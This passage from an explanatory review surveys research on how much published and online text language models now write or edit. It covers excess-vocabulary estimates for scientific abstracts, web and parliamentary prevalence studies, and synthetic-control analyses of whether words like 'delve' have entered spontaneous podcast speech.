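In the group with the highest scores, about 900 sites that include WordPress.org, Harvard and the Financial Times, 11.6 percent of pages contained model text. In the lowest group, made up of small businesses, local clubs and personal sites, 27.5 percent did. The top group has about 4 percent of the pages and 30 percent of the total score. Weighting each group by its score instead of its number of pages lowers the overall share from 24 percent to between 16 and 21 percent. This range is rough because the weights are averages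 since 2019 and Visokay and colleagues do not give the share for every middle group.

In *DeGenTWeb*, He, Ardi and colleagues (2026) used 15 pages from each site to judge whether models had written most of its articles. Mostly model-written sites made up 20.9 percent of the sites in Common Crawl between January and July 2026, but 13.6 percent of those that Bing returned for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025. Part of the gap is due to the different dates, since the share in Common Crawl was growing. For about two-thirds of the questions, the first 20 results included at least one such site. The researchers treat both percentages as minimums because the free detector they used misses text from the newest models.

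People don't follow links at random, though, and Common Crawl misses much of what they read, including pages behind logins or inside apps and most pages on the big social networks. Newspapers are a useful check because people read them. An audit cited by Visokay and colleagues examined 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. It found signs of model use in about 9 percent of them, mostly at small local outlets.

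Some model-written text now reaches people who never visit a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults and found that around six in ten opened at least one search page with an AI-generated summary in March 2025. The records show that the summaries were on the screen, but not whether anyone read them.

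### Conversations with chatbots

A chatbot's reply, unlike a web page, is something the user asked for and is likely to read. According to Bestvater and colleagues, about half of American adults say they use chatbots and 24 percent say they do so daily, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people. Fairly few use them for the kind of talk people have with friends. The Next Web reports that in the same survey, 10 percent had turned to a chatbot for emotional support and 4 percent for companionship.

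ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) takes these numbers from an interview with Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT. Fry also said that people make about a fifth as many search-like requests to ChatGPT as to Google. Someone who used to look up a question and read a human-written page may now read a model's answer instead, so model-written text can replace human-written text as well as add to what people read. Each week, 250 million people use ChatGPT by voice, either to dictate or to hold a spoken conversation in which they hear the model's phrasing and answer aloud.

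A weekly user might ask one question or talk to the program all day, so these numbers measure how many people use it but are a poor guide to how much they use it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of tasks, the longer they have had it. None of these sources includes a count of the words people read.

A hypothetical person who reads 5,000 words on the web each day, a fifth of them on pages with model-written text, sees at most 1,000 model-written words, and fewer if people wrote parts of those pages. Five chatbot replies of 200 words each also total 1,000 words, all model-written. So a moderately heavy chatbot user may read at least as much model-written text from the chatbot as from the web. Roughly half of American adults don't use chatbots, and they encounter model-written text only in web pages, search summaries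 and other people's emails.

### Many private conversations, few models

The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares the growth of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. These five chatbots account for much of the world's conversation with machines. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in less than half the time Facebook took.

Television viewers hear the same sentence at the same moment and know that others heard it. A catchphrase can spread the next morning because people recognize it, and repeating it shows that the speaker saw the program. Two students who ask a chatbot about the causes of a war, however, get different answers, and neither sees the other's. If both answers contain "delve" because the model tends to use it, the students still have no common memory of the word and may not notice where they got it.

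Chatbots are weaker than television at popularizing phrases that people repeat on purpose. They may be better at changing how often people use ordinary words, because a model's slight tendency to favor a word recurs across a huge number of conversations without drawing attention.

Individual quirks tend to cancel out in ordinary conversation. In a town of 1,000 people who talk equally often, a resident who overuses "delve" supplies a thousandth of the talk, and someone else's fondness for "look into" offsets the effect. If one chatbot supplies a fifth of what everyone in the town hears, its overuse of "delve" reaches all of them and nothing offsets it. Chatbots from five companies with different quirks would offset some of one another's effects, but less so if the companies' models are becoming harder to tell apart, as Geng and colleagues' results suggest.

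A few providers can also suddenly change the language that many people read. When OpenAI replaces a model, hundreds of millions of people start to receive a different mix of words within days, whereas a television presenter's retirement affects one program. Han's proposed check relies on the dates of those replacements. But the dates only roughly mark when a given person's exposure changed, because free and paying users may have different versions and some people use the models through other companies' products.

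## What changed in written English after ChatGPT

Scientific papers are the best-measured case of change in written English since ChatGPT's release. Databases hold millions of abstracts, nearly all dated, and an abstract from 2024 serves the same purpose as one from 2019 at about the same length. A sudden jump in a word's frequency is therefore unlikely to come from a change in the kind of text researchers are counting.

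### Excess vocabulary

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method epidemiologists used to estimate deaths from COVID-19. The epidemiologists projected the number of deaths expected in an ordinary year and subtracted it from the actual number. Kobak and colleagues did the same for word use in 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in the biomedical database PubMed.

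For each word, they found the share of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once. They then projected the share for 2024 from those for 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected it:

q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

Here p is the observed share in a given year and q is the projected share for 2024. The formula assumes that a word keeps growing for two more years at its last yearly rate. If the word was becoming rarer, the "max" sets the growth to zero, so the projection stays at the 2022 level. Projections therefore tend to be too high, which makes the excess smaller.

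Kobak and colleagues estimated a word's excess use in 2024 abstracts by projecting its 2021–2022 trend forward and subtracting the projected share from the observed one. Suppose, using invented yearly shares, that 10.0 percent of abstracts contained "potential" in 2021 and 10.5 percent in 2022. The projection for 2024 is then 10.5 + 2 × 0.5, or 11.5 percent. If 16.7 percent of the 2024 abstracts contained the word, the excess is 5.2 percentage points, which is the excess they measured for "potential". For rare words, they also divided the observed share by the projected one. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected, and "underscores" almost 14 times as often.

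If models caused the whole excess, they wrote or edited at least 5.2 percent of the 2024 abstracts, because that many would not otherwise contain "potential". The true share is probably higher, since the excess does not include abstracts that a model edited without adding "potential" or that contained the word before a model edited them.

A list of words gives a better lower bound on model use than a single word. Kobak and colleagues measured the share of abstracts containing at least one word from a list, projected what that share would have been without language models, and subtracted the projection from the actual share. A longer list catches more of the edited abstracts, but a list with too many common words is useless because almost every human-written abstract already contains one of them. A list of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate list of ten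 common words, including "across", "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and estimated that models processed at least 13.5 percent of PubMed abstracts in 2024, or about 200,000 papers.

The calculation assumes that nothing else made these words more common, which is plausible given the kind of words involved. When Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis on earlier years, the words with a large excess were mostly nouns for new subjects, such as "zika" in 2017 and "remdesivir" during the pandemic. They found 190 excess words in 2021 and 454 in 2024. The 2024 words were almost all style words, and two-thirds were verbs. A new disease gives scientists something new to write about, but it is hard to think of a discovery that would lead thousands of them to start using "showcasing".

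The bound was about 5 percent for papers from Britain and Australia, about 20 percent for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41 percent for computational papers from China. Kobak and colleagues warn that these figures may exaggerate the differences in chatbot use, because native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting words that chatbots overuse.

*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated model use over the same period by a different method. The researchers collected 1.1 million papers from 15 Nature journals and from arXiv and bioRxiv, two servers on which scientists post papers before peer review. They measured how often words occur in human papers and in text that a model produced from them, then found the mixture of the two that best matched each month's papers. They estimated that by September 2024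 models had substantially altered 22.5 percent of the sentences in computer science abstracts, 7.7 percent in mathematics and 8.9 percent in the Nature journals. The method still estimated 2.4 percent for computer science in November 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, so a few percentage points of each figure are probably error.

### Later estimates

These figures are now two years old, and the later ones are much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, also improved the method. They treat the share of texts that contain a word as a mixture, like the frequency of marker words on the web:

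q = (1 − β)·p_human + β·p_model

where β is the share of texts that a model helped to write, p_human is the word's frequency in unaided texts and p_model its frequency in aided ones. Solving for β gives

β = (q − p_human) / (p_model − p_human)

Nobody knows p_model, but it can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human).

In December 2025, 50 percent of the abstracts in the collection contained "these", compared with the 33 percent predicted by the trend from 2018 to 2022. The older method would use the difference, 17 percent, as a lower bound on the share of abstracts edited with a language model. But a model doesn't raise the count when it adds "these" to an abstract that would have contained the word anyway, as a third of them would. The excess therefore has to come from the other 67 percent, which raises the bound to 17 out of 67, or 25 percent.

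Holzwarth and colleagues then tried word lists of different lengths and kept the one with the highest bound. Nearly every text that a model has edited should contain at least one word from this list, so they treat the bound as an estimate of the share of edited texts. In simulated collections with a known share, the estimate was off by less than two percentage points. But the simulation chose each word independently, while in real papers the words cluster together. This makes an edited text more likely to contain none of them, so the estimates for real papers may be too low.

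They applied this to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. The last column covers random 255-word passages, about the length of an abstract, because a model has more chances to add a characteristic word to a long section.

| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025, 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 11% | 34% | 50% | 63% | 59% |
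| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 11% | 30% | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| Whole paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% | 40% |

By the end of 2025, about nine in ten papers showed signs of a model's help somewhere, but only four in ten passages did. Scientists seem to use models most where they persuade or summarize and least where they list what they did. The estimates are also consistent with a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70 percent of respondents said they used models for help with writing.

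### Whole papers

Abstracts are short and heavily polished, so changes in their wording may not extend to the rest of a paper. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, counted twelve LLM-associated words and their inflected forms in the main text of 2.4 million biomedical papers published between 2021 and July 2025. About 3 percent of the papers used "underscore" in 2022 and nearly 30 percent in 2025. The share that used it at least six times rose from 0.013 percent to 1.37 percent.

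The words also began to appear together more often. The share of papers containing "delve" that also contained "underscore" rose from 7 percent in 2022 to 59 percent in 2024. The correlation between how often a paper used "underscore" and how often it used "pivotal" rose from 0.03 to 0.45. If scientists had been picking up these words one at a time, from colleagues or from reading, the words would be less likely to appear in the same papers. A chatbot can add them all when it rewrites a paper. This suggests that scientists were using chatbots, although someone who reads a lot of model text could also pick up several of the words at once.

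Kousha and Thelwall checked whether science as a whole had simply become wordier by pairing each word with a conventional equivalent and comparing how often the two appeared in titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus, another large database. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of papers using "delve" rose fifteenfold, from 0.07 to 1.05 percent, while the share using "investigate" rose from 17.8 to 19.4 percent. All twelve conventional words became more common, so the words paired with them had not displaced them. Longer abstracts would explain part of this general rise, as would the choice of comparison words, which included "enhance" and "highlight", words that language models also use heavily.

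If "delve" and "investigate" are treated as two variants of one expression, "delve" accounted for about 0.4 percent of uses in 2022 and 5 percent in 2024, which is still near the bottom of an S-shaped curve of language change.

Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, extended the count to 80 words and to every field of science, using 1.25 million papers from the publisher MDPI. The table gives the percentage of papers that contain each word:

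| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| enhance | 28.1 | 29.2 | 37.1 | 52.1 | 65.3 |
| robust | 16.7 | 16.0 | 19.3 | 28.6 | 41.8 |
| underscores | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 22.8 |
| intricate | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| delve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| thus | 58.6 | 57.1 | 57.2 | 56.5 | 52.8 |

Thirty of the 80 words, including "delve", became less common in 2025, while others kept rising. "Thus" has declined since ChatGPT's release, and models may have caused this too, since their edits can remove words as well as add them. The increases were largest in social science, environmental science and electronic engineering journals and smaller in the life sciences. MDPI is not typical of scientific publishing, though. Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least 21 percent of abstracts in its journals were written or edited with LLMs in 2024, compared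 with at least 7 percent for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together.

### Sentence structure in preprints

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, measured vocabulary and syntax in the abstracts of 638,937 preprints posted up to April 2026. They kept four collections separate: three from arXiv that begin in 2015 (artificial intelligence, quantitative biology and statistics) and one from medRxiv that begins in 2019 (medicine).

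Scientific prose was changing before 2022, so a plain comparison of averages before and after ChatGPT would count old trends as new effects. Hubarava and Ineichen used an interrupted time series, a regression that estimates the old trend and tests whether it changed at a given date:

yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Iₜ + β₃Tₜ + εₜ

- yₜ is the average of some feature in month t, such as the number of times "across" occurs per 1,000 words.
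- β₀ is the level at the start of the series, and β₁ is the change per month before ChatGPT.
- Iₜ is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, so β₂ is any sudden jump at that date.
- Tₜ is 0 before November 2022 and then counts the months since, so β₃ is the change in the slope. From that date the feature changes by β₁ + β₃ per month.
- εₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Hubarava and Ineichen put words, syllables and sentence structure on one scale by dividing each feature's yearly β₃ by its standard deviation before ChatGPT. As an invented example, suppose that "across" had been gaining 0.01 uses per 1,000 words each month, and that after ChatGPT's release it gained 0.06. Then β₃, the change in the monthly gain, is 0.05, or 0.6 a year. If the standard deviation was 0.1, the result is 6, which is close to the 6.10 that they found for "across" in artificial intelligence abstracts.

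| Feature | Artificial intelligence | Quantitative biology | Statistics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "across" | 6.10 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 3.10 |
| syllables per word | 4.15 | 3.78 | 2.75 | 1.24 |
| em dashes | 2.35 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 2.84 |
| maximum depth of sentence structure | −2.13 | −1.31 | −1.69 | −1.88 |
| lists of three | 2.69 | 1.14 | 1.60 | 0.55 |
| conjunctions such as "and" | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.92 | −0.59 |
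| hedging words | −1.31 | −0.56 | −0.98 | 0.81 |

A negative number means that the trend's slope decreased, so the feature may still be rising, only more slowly. The method misses words that rise and then fall. "Delve" rose sharply after 2022, but its slope change was slightly negative and not statistically significant, because the line fitted to the whole period after 2022 averages the rise with the decline. To catch such cases, Hubarava and Ineichen also extended the earlier trend through 2023 and 2024 and measured how far the actual figures lay above or below it.

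"Across" is too ordinary to arouse suspicion, and its use kept rising after notorious words such as "delve" had peaked. Abstracts scored worse on standard readability formulas, which combine word length and sentence length, mainly because their words got longer. In the three arXiv collections, sentence length accounted for between 1 and 13 percent of the change in one common formula. The formulas only count syllables and words, so the worse scores don't establish that people find the newer abstracts harder to read.

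The depth of a sentence is the number of words in its longest chain of grammatical dependence. "The model failed" has a depth of three, because "the" depends on "model" and "model" depends on "failed". "The model that the team trained failed" has a depth of five, because the chain runs from "the" through "team", "trained" and "model" to "failed". In all four collections, the trends in the depth of each abstract's deepest sentence and in how much depth varied within an abstract turned downward.

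Noun stacks may be part of the reason. "The rate of the error" has a depth of four, while "the error rate" has a depth of two. Hubarava and Ineichen found fewer articles and similar words inside prepositional phrases, such as the second "the" in "the rate of the error". These words fell from 40.6 to 24.5 per 1,000 words in artificial intelligence abstracts and also declined in the other collections. Adjectives and nouns placed before another noun became more common relative to prepositional phrases. This resembles the noun stacks that Clark and colleagues found in model text, but overall frequencies can't show that writers replaced one construction with the other.

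Other measures of syntax showed no consistent change. Conjunctions such as "and" became relatively more frequent in the arXiv collections and less frequent in medicine, and the distance between grammatically linked words changed inconsistently. Titles changed in the same direction as abstracts on only 51 to 74 percent of the features, depending on the collection. All of the syntactic figures come from an automatic parser, and Hubarava and Ineichen did not check its accuracy on these abstracts.

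To test the date, they also reran the regression with the break set in January of 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021. November 2022 gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons, but the earlier dates often gave smaller changes in the same direction, which suggests that some of these trends had begun before ChatGPT.

*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (2026) reports that LLM-associated words became more common in grant abstracts from three funding agencies, while sentence length, the number of sentences and abstract length hardly changed. These results don't contradict the syntactic findings, because a sentence can lose syntactic depth without getting shorter, and the grant study did not measure depth. Sentence length also barely changed in most of the preprints.

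### Separating style from topic

Word frequencies also change because subjects change. Papers in a field that starts working on chatbots will use "prompt" more often, whether people or chatbots write them. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* separates the effect of changing subjects from that of LLM use in research on natural language processing, the field that builds language models. It compares the full text of 20,259 papers from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from July 2023 to the end of 2024. Of almost 72,000 words that occur in both periods, 13 percent became significantly more or less frequent.

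The researchers then took a passage from each of 3,000 papers published in 2022 and had GPT-3.5 improve it, using instructions that their colleagues and students said they gave for their own drafts. Editing doesn't change a passage's topic, so models probably caused the change in words whose frequency shifted in both comparisons. Nearly all of these were general words. Between the two periods, writers moved from "use" to "utilize", from "good" to "comprehensive" and from "then" to "subsequently". Technical terms such as "embedding", which became less common, and "prompt", which became more common, changed in frequency in the published papers but generally not in the improved passages.

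The same design works for grammar. The later papers, like model text, had more adverbial clauses and negations and fewer conjunctions. The most influential feature in the published papers was the frequency of very common words such as "the" and "of", which rose in the later papers but fell when GPT-3.5 edited text. Editing of this kind therefore probably did not cause the rise. Together, the features explained about 6 percent of the variation between the two periods in published papers, compared with 29 percent of the variation between the original and improved passages. A smaller figure for published papers is to be expected if only some of the later paragraphs had been through a model.

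Student writing has changed in a similar way. Mak and Walasek compared 4,820 student research reports from 2016 to 2025 and found that vocabulary and formality shifted after ChatGPT, and that the tone became more positive. When they had a GPT model rewrite reports from before ChatGPT, it produced several of the same shifts. Their results appear in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of the growing use of antithesis (setting one idea against another) in language-processing papers.

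### Uncertain authorship

These comparisons show that models can produce the changes, but not whether a model wrote any particular sentence. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) estimates that models were used in writing more than 10 percent of all papers published in 2024 and notes that authors often do not disclose this.

Detection programs can fail to distinguish text polished by a language model from the original. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) reports a test on 100 abstracts and on versions of them polished by four different models. One detector labeled 17 of the originals as machine-written, compared with 13 to 25 of the polished versions, depending on the model. Another flagged 2 originals and at most 3 polished versions.

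*Lexical Diffusion* compares articles in one ophthalmology journal by whether their authors declared help from generative AI. Those with a declaration used more LLM-associated words in their discussion sections, while ordinary academic words were equally common in both groups. This links the vocabulary to the tool more directly than a trend over time can. But some authors in the other group may have used a chatbot without declaring it, and comparing two groups of articles provides little evidence about whether anyone's own vocabulary has changed.

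The equation that Holzwarth and colleagues use, like the correction for detectors' mistakes on web pages, works only if unaided writing has continued its earlier trend. For "these", they assumed that 33 percent of unaided abstracts would contain the word in December 2025, and concluded that models had helped with at least 25 percent of abstracts. If scientists had picked up the habit from chatbots, and 40 percent of unaided abstracts now contained the word, the same PubMed data would give a bound of 10 out of 60, or 17 percent. If 50 percent did, the bound would be zero.

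Some estimates are very sensitive to the assumed share of papers that would have contained certain words without chatbots. Of the papers by American scientists, 93 percent contained at least one word from a fixed list of 251 in 2022, and 97 percent did in 2025. The published estimate that 39 percent had a model's help implies that about 95 percent would have contained a listed word without chatbots. If the true figure was 96 percent, only about 25 percent had help, and if it was 94 percent, half did. For papers from countries where English is not the main language, the share containing a listed word had much more room to rise, so an error of one percentage point in the assumption changes the estimate less.

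Kobak and colleagues suspect that uptake is much smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing, and Holzwarth and colleagues agree. The evidence supports them, since the words cluster in the same papers and a 28-fold rise within two years is more than people's habits would normally produce. But this is still a judgment, because none of these studies measured the size of uptake. Holzwarth and colleagues add that some people now avoid the words on purpose, which would hide uptake elsewhere, and that nobody knows which effect is stronger.

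## Whether the words have entered spontaneous speech

Researchers have studied unscripted speech to tell whether people have adopted these words themselves or are using language models to write, because someone who answers a question aloud has to find each word within a fraction of a second. This test can miss words that people have adopted only in writing. People say formal words much less often than they write them, and a scientist might start to write "underscore" unaided and never say it.

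### Speeches and talks

A lot of public speech is read aloud from prepared text, which a chatbot may have written. PoliticsHome searched Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, for the phrase "I rise to speak". It found 601 uses in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023. A Labour MP told the site that he and his team treat the phrase as a sign of ChatGPT, and that many MPs use such tools every day to draft letters and speeches. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reports that the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat made a similar accusation in the Commons.

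The count is weak evidence even that members used language models. Members first used the phrase in the Commons almost 200 years ago, according to Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches*. The general election of July 2024 also shortened that year's sittings and brought in more than 300 new members.

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) examined written statements from the British Parliament and motions from the Swedish one. They left out speeches because transcripts keep traces of spontaneous talk that models imitate badly. They trained a classifier on texts written before ChatGPT and on versions that models had written from summaries of those texts. By 2026, it flagged at least one paragraph in more than 15 percent of the British texts and more than 9 percent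 of the Swedish ones. Members who use models for written statements probably use them for some speeches too, so a phrase typical of chatbots in a debate is weak evidence that the phrase has entered spontaneous speech.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared the writing and speech of machine-learning researchers. They collected more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from three conferences and counted eight words that ChatGPT favors, including "significant", "crucial" and "capabilities". At the conference they examined most closely, these words became more common after 2022 in both abstracts and talks, though the increase was smaller in the talks. To check whether other words had increased as much, they repeated the count for many groups of about equally common words. The increase for the eight words was 3.4 standard deviations from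 the average of comparable groups in the abstracts and 5.8 in the talks.

The researchers acknowledge that the speakers may have used a language model to prepare their talks or slides. People in machine learning also had more reason to talk about "capabilities" in 2024 than in 2021.

Yakura and colleagues found a similar pattern in 360,445 talks from the YouTube channels of research institutions. Speakers used "delve", "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" more often after ChatGPT's release. Most academic talks are also prepared, so the team looked for a large collection of unprepared speech.

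### Screening podcasts for unscripted talk

The July 2026 version of the study starts with 1,407,131 English-language podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. The researchers first dropped very short and very long episodes, then used a program that tells voices apart to check ten minutes from the middle of each remaining episode. They kept the 931,450 episodes with at least two speakers and at least four exchanges.

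Two people can still read from a script, so the team added a second filter. Three coders, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated 399 episodes from 1 (clearly scripted) to 4 (clearly spontaneous). They listened for fillers such as "um", repetitions, hesitations and wrong words, and counted five of these in 30 seconds as a mark of spontaneous speech. The team then trained a classifier to predict the ratings from the sound alone, and it was about 90 percent accurate on episodes not used in training. The team kept the 824,634 episodes that scored above 3, a total of 737,083 hours of audio.

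They transcribed every episode with the same program, since a change of transcription software near the end of 2022 could have produced a false rise in "delve". In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched to software that keeps filler words. They also used a language model to discard irrelevant uses of words, such as "swift" when it refers to Taylor Swift, a programming language, a banking network or a telescope.

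### Building a synthetic control

Yakura and colleagues estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, a method economists have used to judge California's tobacco control program by comparing the state with a weighted mix of other states that matched it before the program began. Yakura and colleagues compared "delve" with a weighted mix of other words that matched it before ChatGPT's release.

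1. For each month, they measured the share of episodes that contain "delve" in any of its forms at least once, going back six years before ChatGPT's release.
2. They removed the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve" from the pool of comparison words. If speakers replaced "explore" with "delve", "explore" would become rarer because of the chatbot and would make a poor comparison.
3. They kept only the half of the remaining words that GPT models neither strongly overuse nor strongly avoid when they edit text.
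4. From these, they chose the 100 words whose monthly shares had been closest to those of "delve" over the six years.
5. They gave each of the 100 words a weight so that the weighted mix followed "delve" as closely as possible up to November 2022.
6. They kept the weights fixed and followed the same mix after November 2022. The gap between "delve" and the mix is the estimated effect.

In symbols, the synthetic control in month t is

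ŷₜ = w₁x₁ₜ + w₂x₂ₜ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ₜ

where x₁ₜ is the frequency of the first comparison word in that month and w₁ is its weight. No weight can be negative, and together they add up to 1, so the mix can't go above the commonest comparison word or below the rarest.

For "delve" in science and technology podcasts, only 11 of the 100 words received more than a negligible weight. The largest weights went to "arc" (0.236), "dose" (0.198), "convey" (0.161), "trauma" (0.121) and "Mars" (0.107), which together make up 82 percent of the total. These words have little to do with delving, but the method requires only words that were about as common as "delve" and whose use had changed in much the same way.

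### The placebo test

A gap between "delve" and its synthetic control is weak evidence by itself, because no synthetic control predicts a word perfectly. Yakura and colleagues therefore measured how much worse the prediction became after ChatGPT's release. They squared each month's gap, then divided the average square after the release by the average before it. For "delve" the ratio was 4.18, so the typical gap was about twice as large after the release as before.

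They then gave each of the 100 comparison words the same treatment, as if ChatGPT had favored "dose" or "Mars". Each word got its own synthetic control and its own ratio. Since ChatGPT has no strong preference for these words, their ratios indicate how large a ratio can get through ordinary changes in what people talk about. If r of the n placebo words have a ratio at least as large as that of "delve", then

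p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

None of the 100 comparison words had a ratio as large as that of "delve", so p = 1/101, or about 0.01, the smallest value the test can give. When the team changed the method, for example by dropping the filters on meaning and GPT preference or by weighting all 100 words by their similarity to "delve", p was 0.05 or less. The exception was a version with only ten comparison words, in which "delve" still had the largest ratio but p could not be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09.

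In a second placebo test, Yakura and colleagues measured how much the trend in use of the 36 words that GPT models favor most changed at 28 earlier dates. The 18 months after each date ended before ChatGPT's release. The average change was close to zero at all 28 dates, but the trend turned clearly upward at the actual release. A rise already under way in 2020 or 2021 would therefore not explain the result, although the test can't rule out something else that began in late 2022.

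### How much the words rose

Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcasts with "delve" was 44 percent above the synthetic control, with a 95 percent interval of 22 to 63 percent. The table compares that period with the last six months of data, November 2025 to April 2026:

| Podcasts | Months 13–18 | p | Last six months | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | 0.010 | −15% | 0.25 |
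| Education | +32% | 0.059 | −11% | 0.49 |
| Business | +31% | 0.040 | −30% | 0.069 |
| Sample across categories | +9% | 0.22 | −35% | 0.050 |
| Sports | −7% | 0.66 | −38% | 0.21 |

For the first period, the team tested only for a rise, because it had predicted one. Testing for falls as well would roughly double those p-values, and only science and technology would then stay below 0.05. In the 2025 version of the study, which used a smaller collection, the team found significant rises in science, business and education podcasts but not in religion or sports. It later dropped religious podcasts because only 16 percent of those it had collected contained a real conversation.

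The evidence that people are saying these words more often is good for science podcasts and weaker for business and education podcasts. For podcasts in general, the rise is too small to distinguish from chance. People who make or appear on podcasts also do not represent English speakers as a whole.

The decline after 2024 is harder to interpret. In science podcasts, speakers may have dropped a word they had picked up, either because the press had made "delve" notorious or because newer models used it less. But in sports podcasts, "delve" ended up 38 percent below its synthetic control without having risen first. Perhaps people who had never adopted the word began to avoid it, or perhaps the mix of comparison words, which the team fitted to data from before the release, no longer predicted how often "delve" would otherwise have been used more than three years later.

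Other words rose besides "delve". Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 rose relative to their synthetic controls (13 clearly) and eight fell (two clearly). "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" were still above their controls at the end of the data. The average change in trend was +0.030 per year on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 11 percent more use after 18 months. The team also reports that the median word's peak was about 50 percent above its control, but a peak overstates a word's typical level.

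The more a model favored a word, the more the word's use in speech tended to rise. The average change was +0.030 for the top 1 percent of words, +0.015 for the top 5 percent and +0.004 for the whole vocabulary. When the team shuffled the GPT scores, the top 1 percent rarely averaged more than +0.013. But a word's GPT score is a poor predictor of how that particular word's use will change. "Underscore", with the second-highest score, became rarer in speech. For "comprehend", which came third, the gap from the synthetic control was no larger after the release than before. Words that the models avoided did not become rarer in speech.

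Speech has changed far less than writing. Biomedical abstracts containing "delves" were 28 times as common in 2024 as projected, while podcasts containing "delve" were at most about one and a half times as common as expected. Scientists may adopt words faster in writing than in speech, but unless the difference is enormous, their own adoption of these words explains only a small part of the rise in abstracts.

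### Comparison words and scripted openings

The synthetic control assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the use of the comparison words. This is hard to guarantee, since a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people could affect almost any word. Yakura and colleagues reply that they excluded the words most likely to be affected, and that even if some others were, the gap would still measure how much a word that ChatGPT favors rose relative to words it treats neutrally. That is a fair reply to doubts about whether there was an effect, but it leaves the size uncertain. If chatbots had raised the use of the comparison words by 5 percent, the true rise in "delve" would be about 51 percent rather than 44.

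Comparison words can also become more or less common for reasons unrelated to language models. "Dose", which makes up a fifth of the synthetic control for "delve", was probably common in 2021 because of COVID-19 vaccines and rarer once the vaccination campaigns ended. But a 20 percent fall in "dose" would lower the synthetic control by only about 4 percent, so it couldn't have produced a 44 percent gap.

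Scripted material is a more serious problem. The two filters check only ten to thirteen minutes from the middle of an episode, but the word counts appear to cover whole episodes, which average 54 minutes and often begin with an introduction that the host reads aloud. A host could easily read a line such as "Today we delve into the history of salt," which a chatbot may have written, and that one sentence would add the episode to the count. Suppose that 5 percent of episodes contained "delve" before ChatGPT. A 44 percent rise would bring the share to 7.2 percent, and a scripted "delve" in one more episode out of every 45 would account for the entire rise.

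Yakura and colleagues mainly use filters to exclude scripted talk, and these work well for episodes that are scripted throughout. They also checked whether a few shows caused the rise in "delve", and found that its rate per word still rose by a factor of about 1.5 without the ten science and technology podcasts that used it most. But neither step removes short scripted passages from otherwise spontaneous episodes. Repeating the count without the first and last few minutes of each episode would show how much of the rise comes from such passages. The team's laboratory experiment avoids this problem because participants described pictures aloud without a script after talking with a chatbot.

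### Synonyms as a baseline

Anderson and colleagues worked on a smaller scale and could check their sources more closely. They chose 17 popular conversational podcasts on science and technology, including *Lex Fridman*, *Radiolab* and *EconTalk*, and listened to an episode of each to check that people were speaking freely. They took equal numbers of episodes of each show from before and after 2022, leaving out that year because ChatGPT came out near its end. This gave them 1,326 episodes and 22.1 million words, about half from each period.

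They looked for 34 words that earlier research had linked to language models. Fourteen of them never occurred, among them "underscore" as a verb. For each of the other 20, they took the natural logarithm of its rate after 2022 divided by its rate before, after adding 0.5 to each count so that very rare words would not give extreme results. A word that became as much commoner as another became rarer would cancel it out. They then averaged the log-ratios, giving each word the weight

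w = 1 / (1/f_after + 1/f_before)

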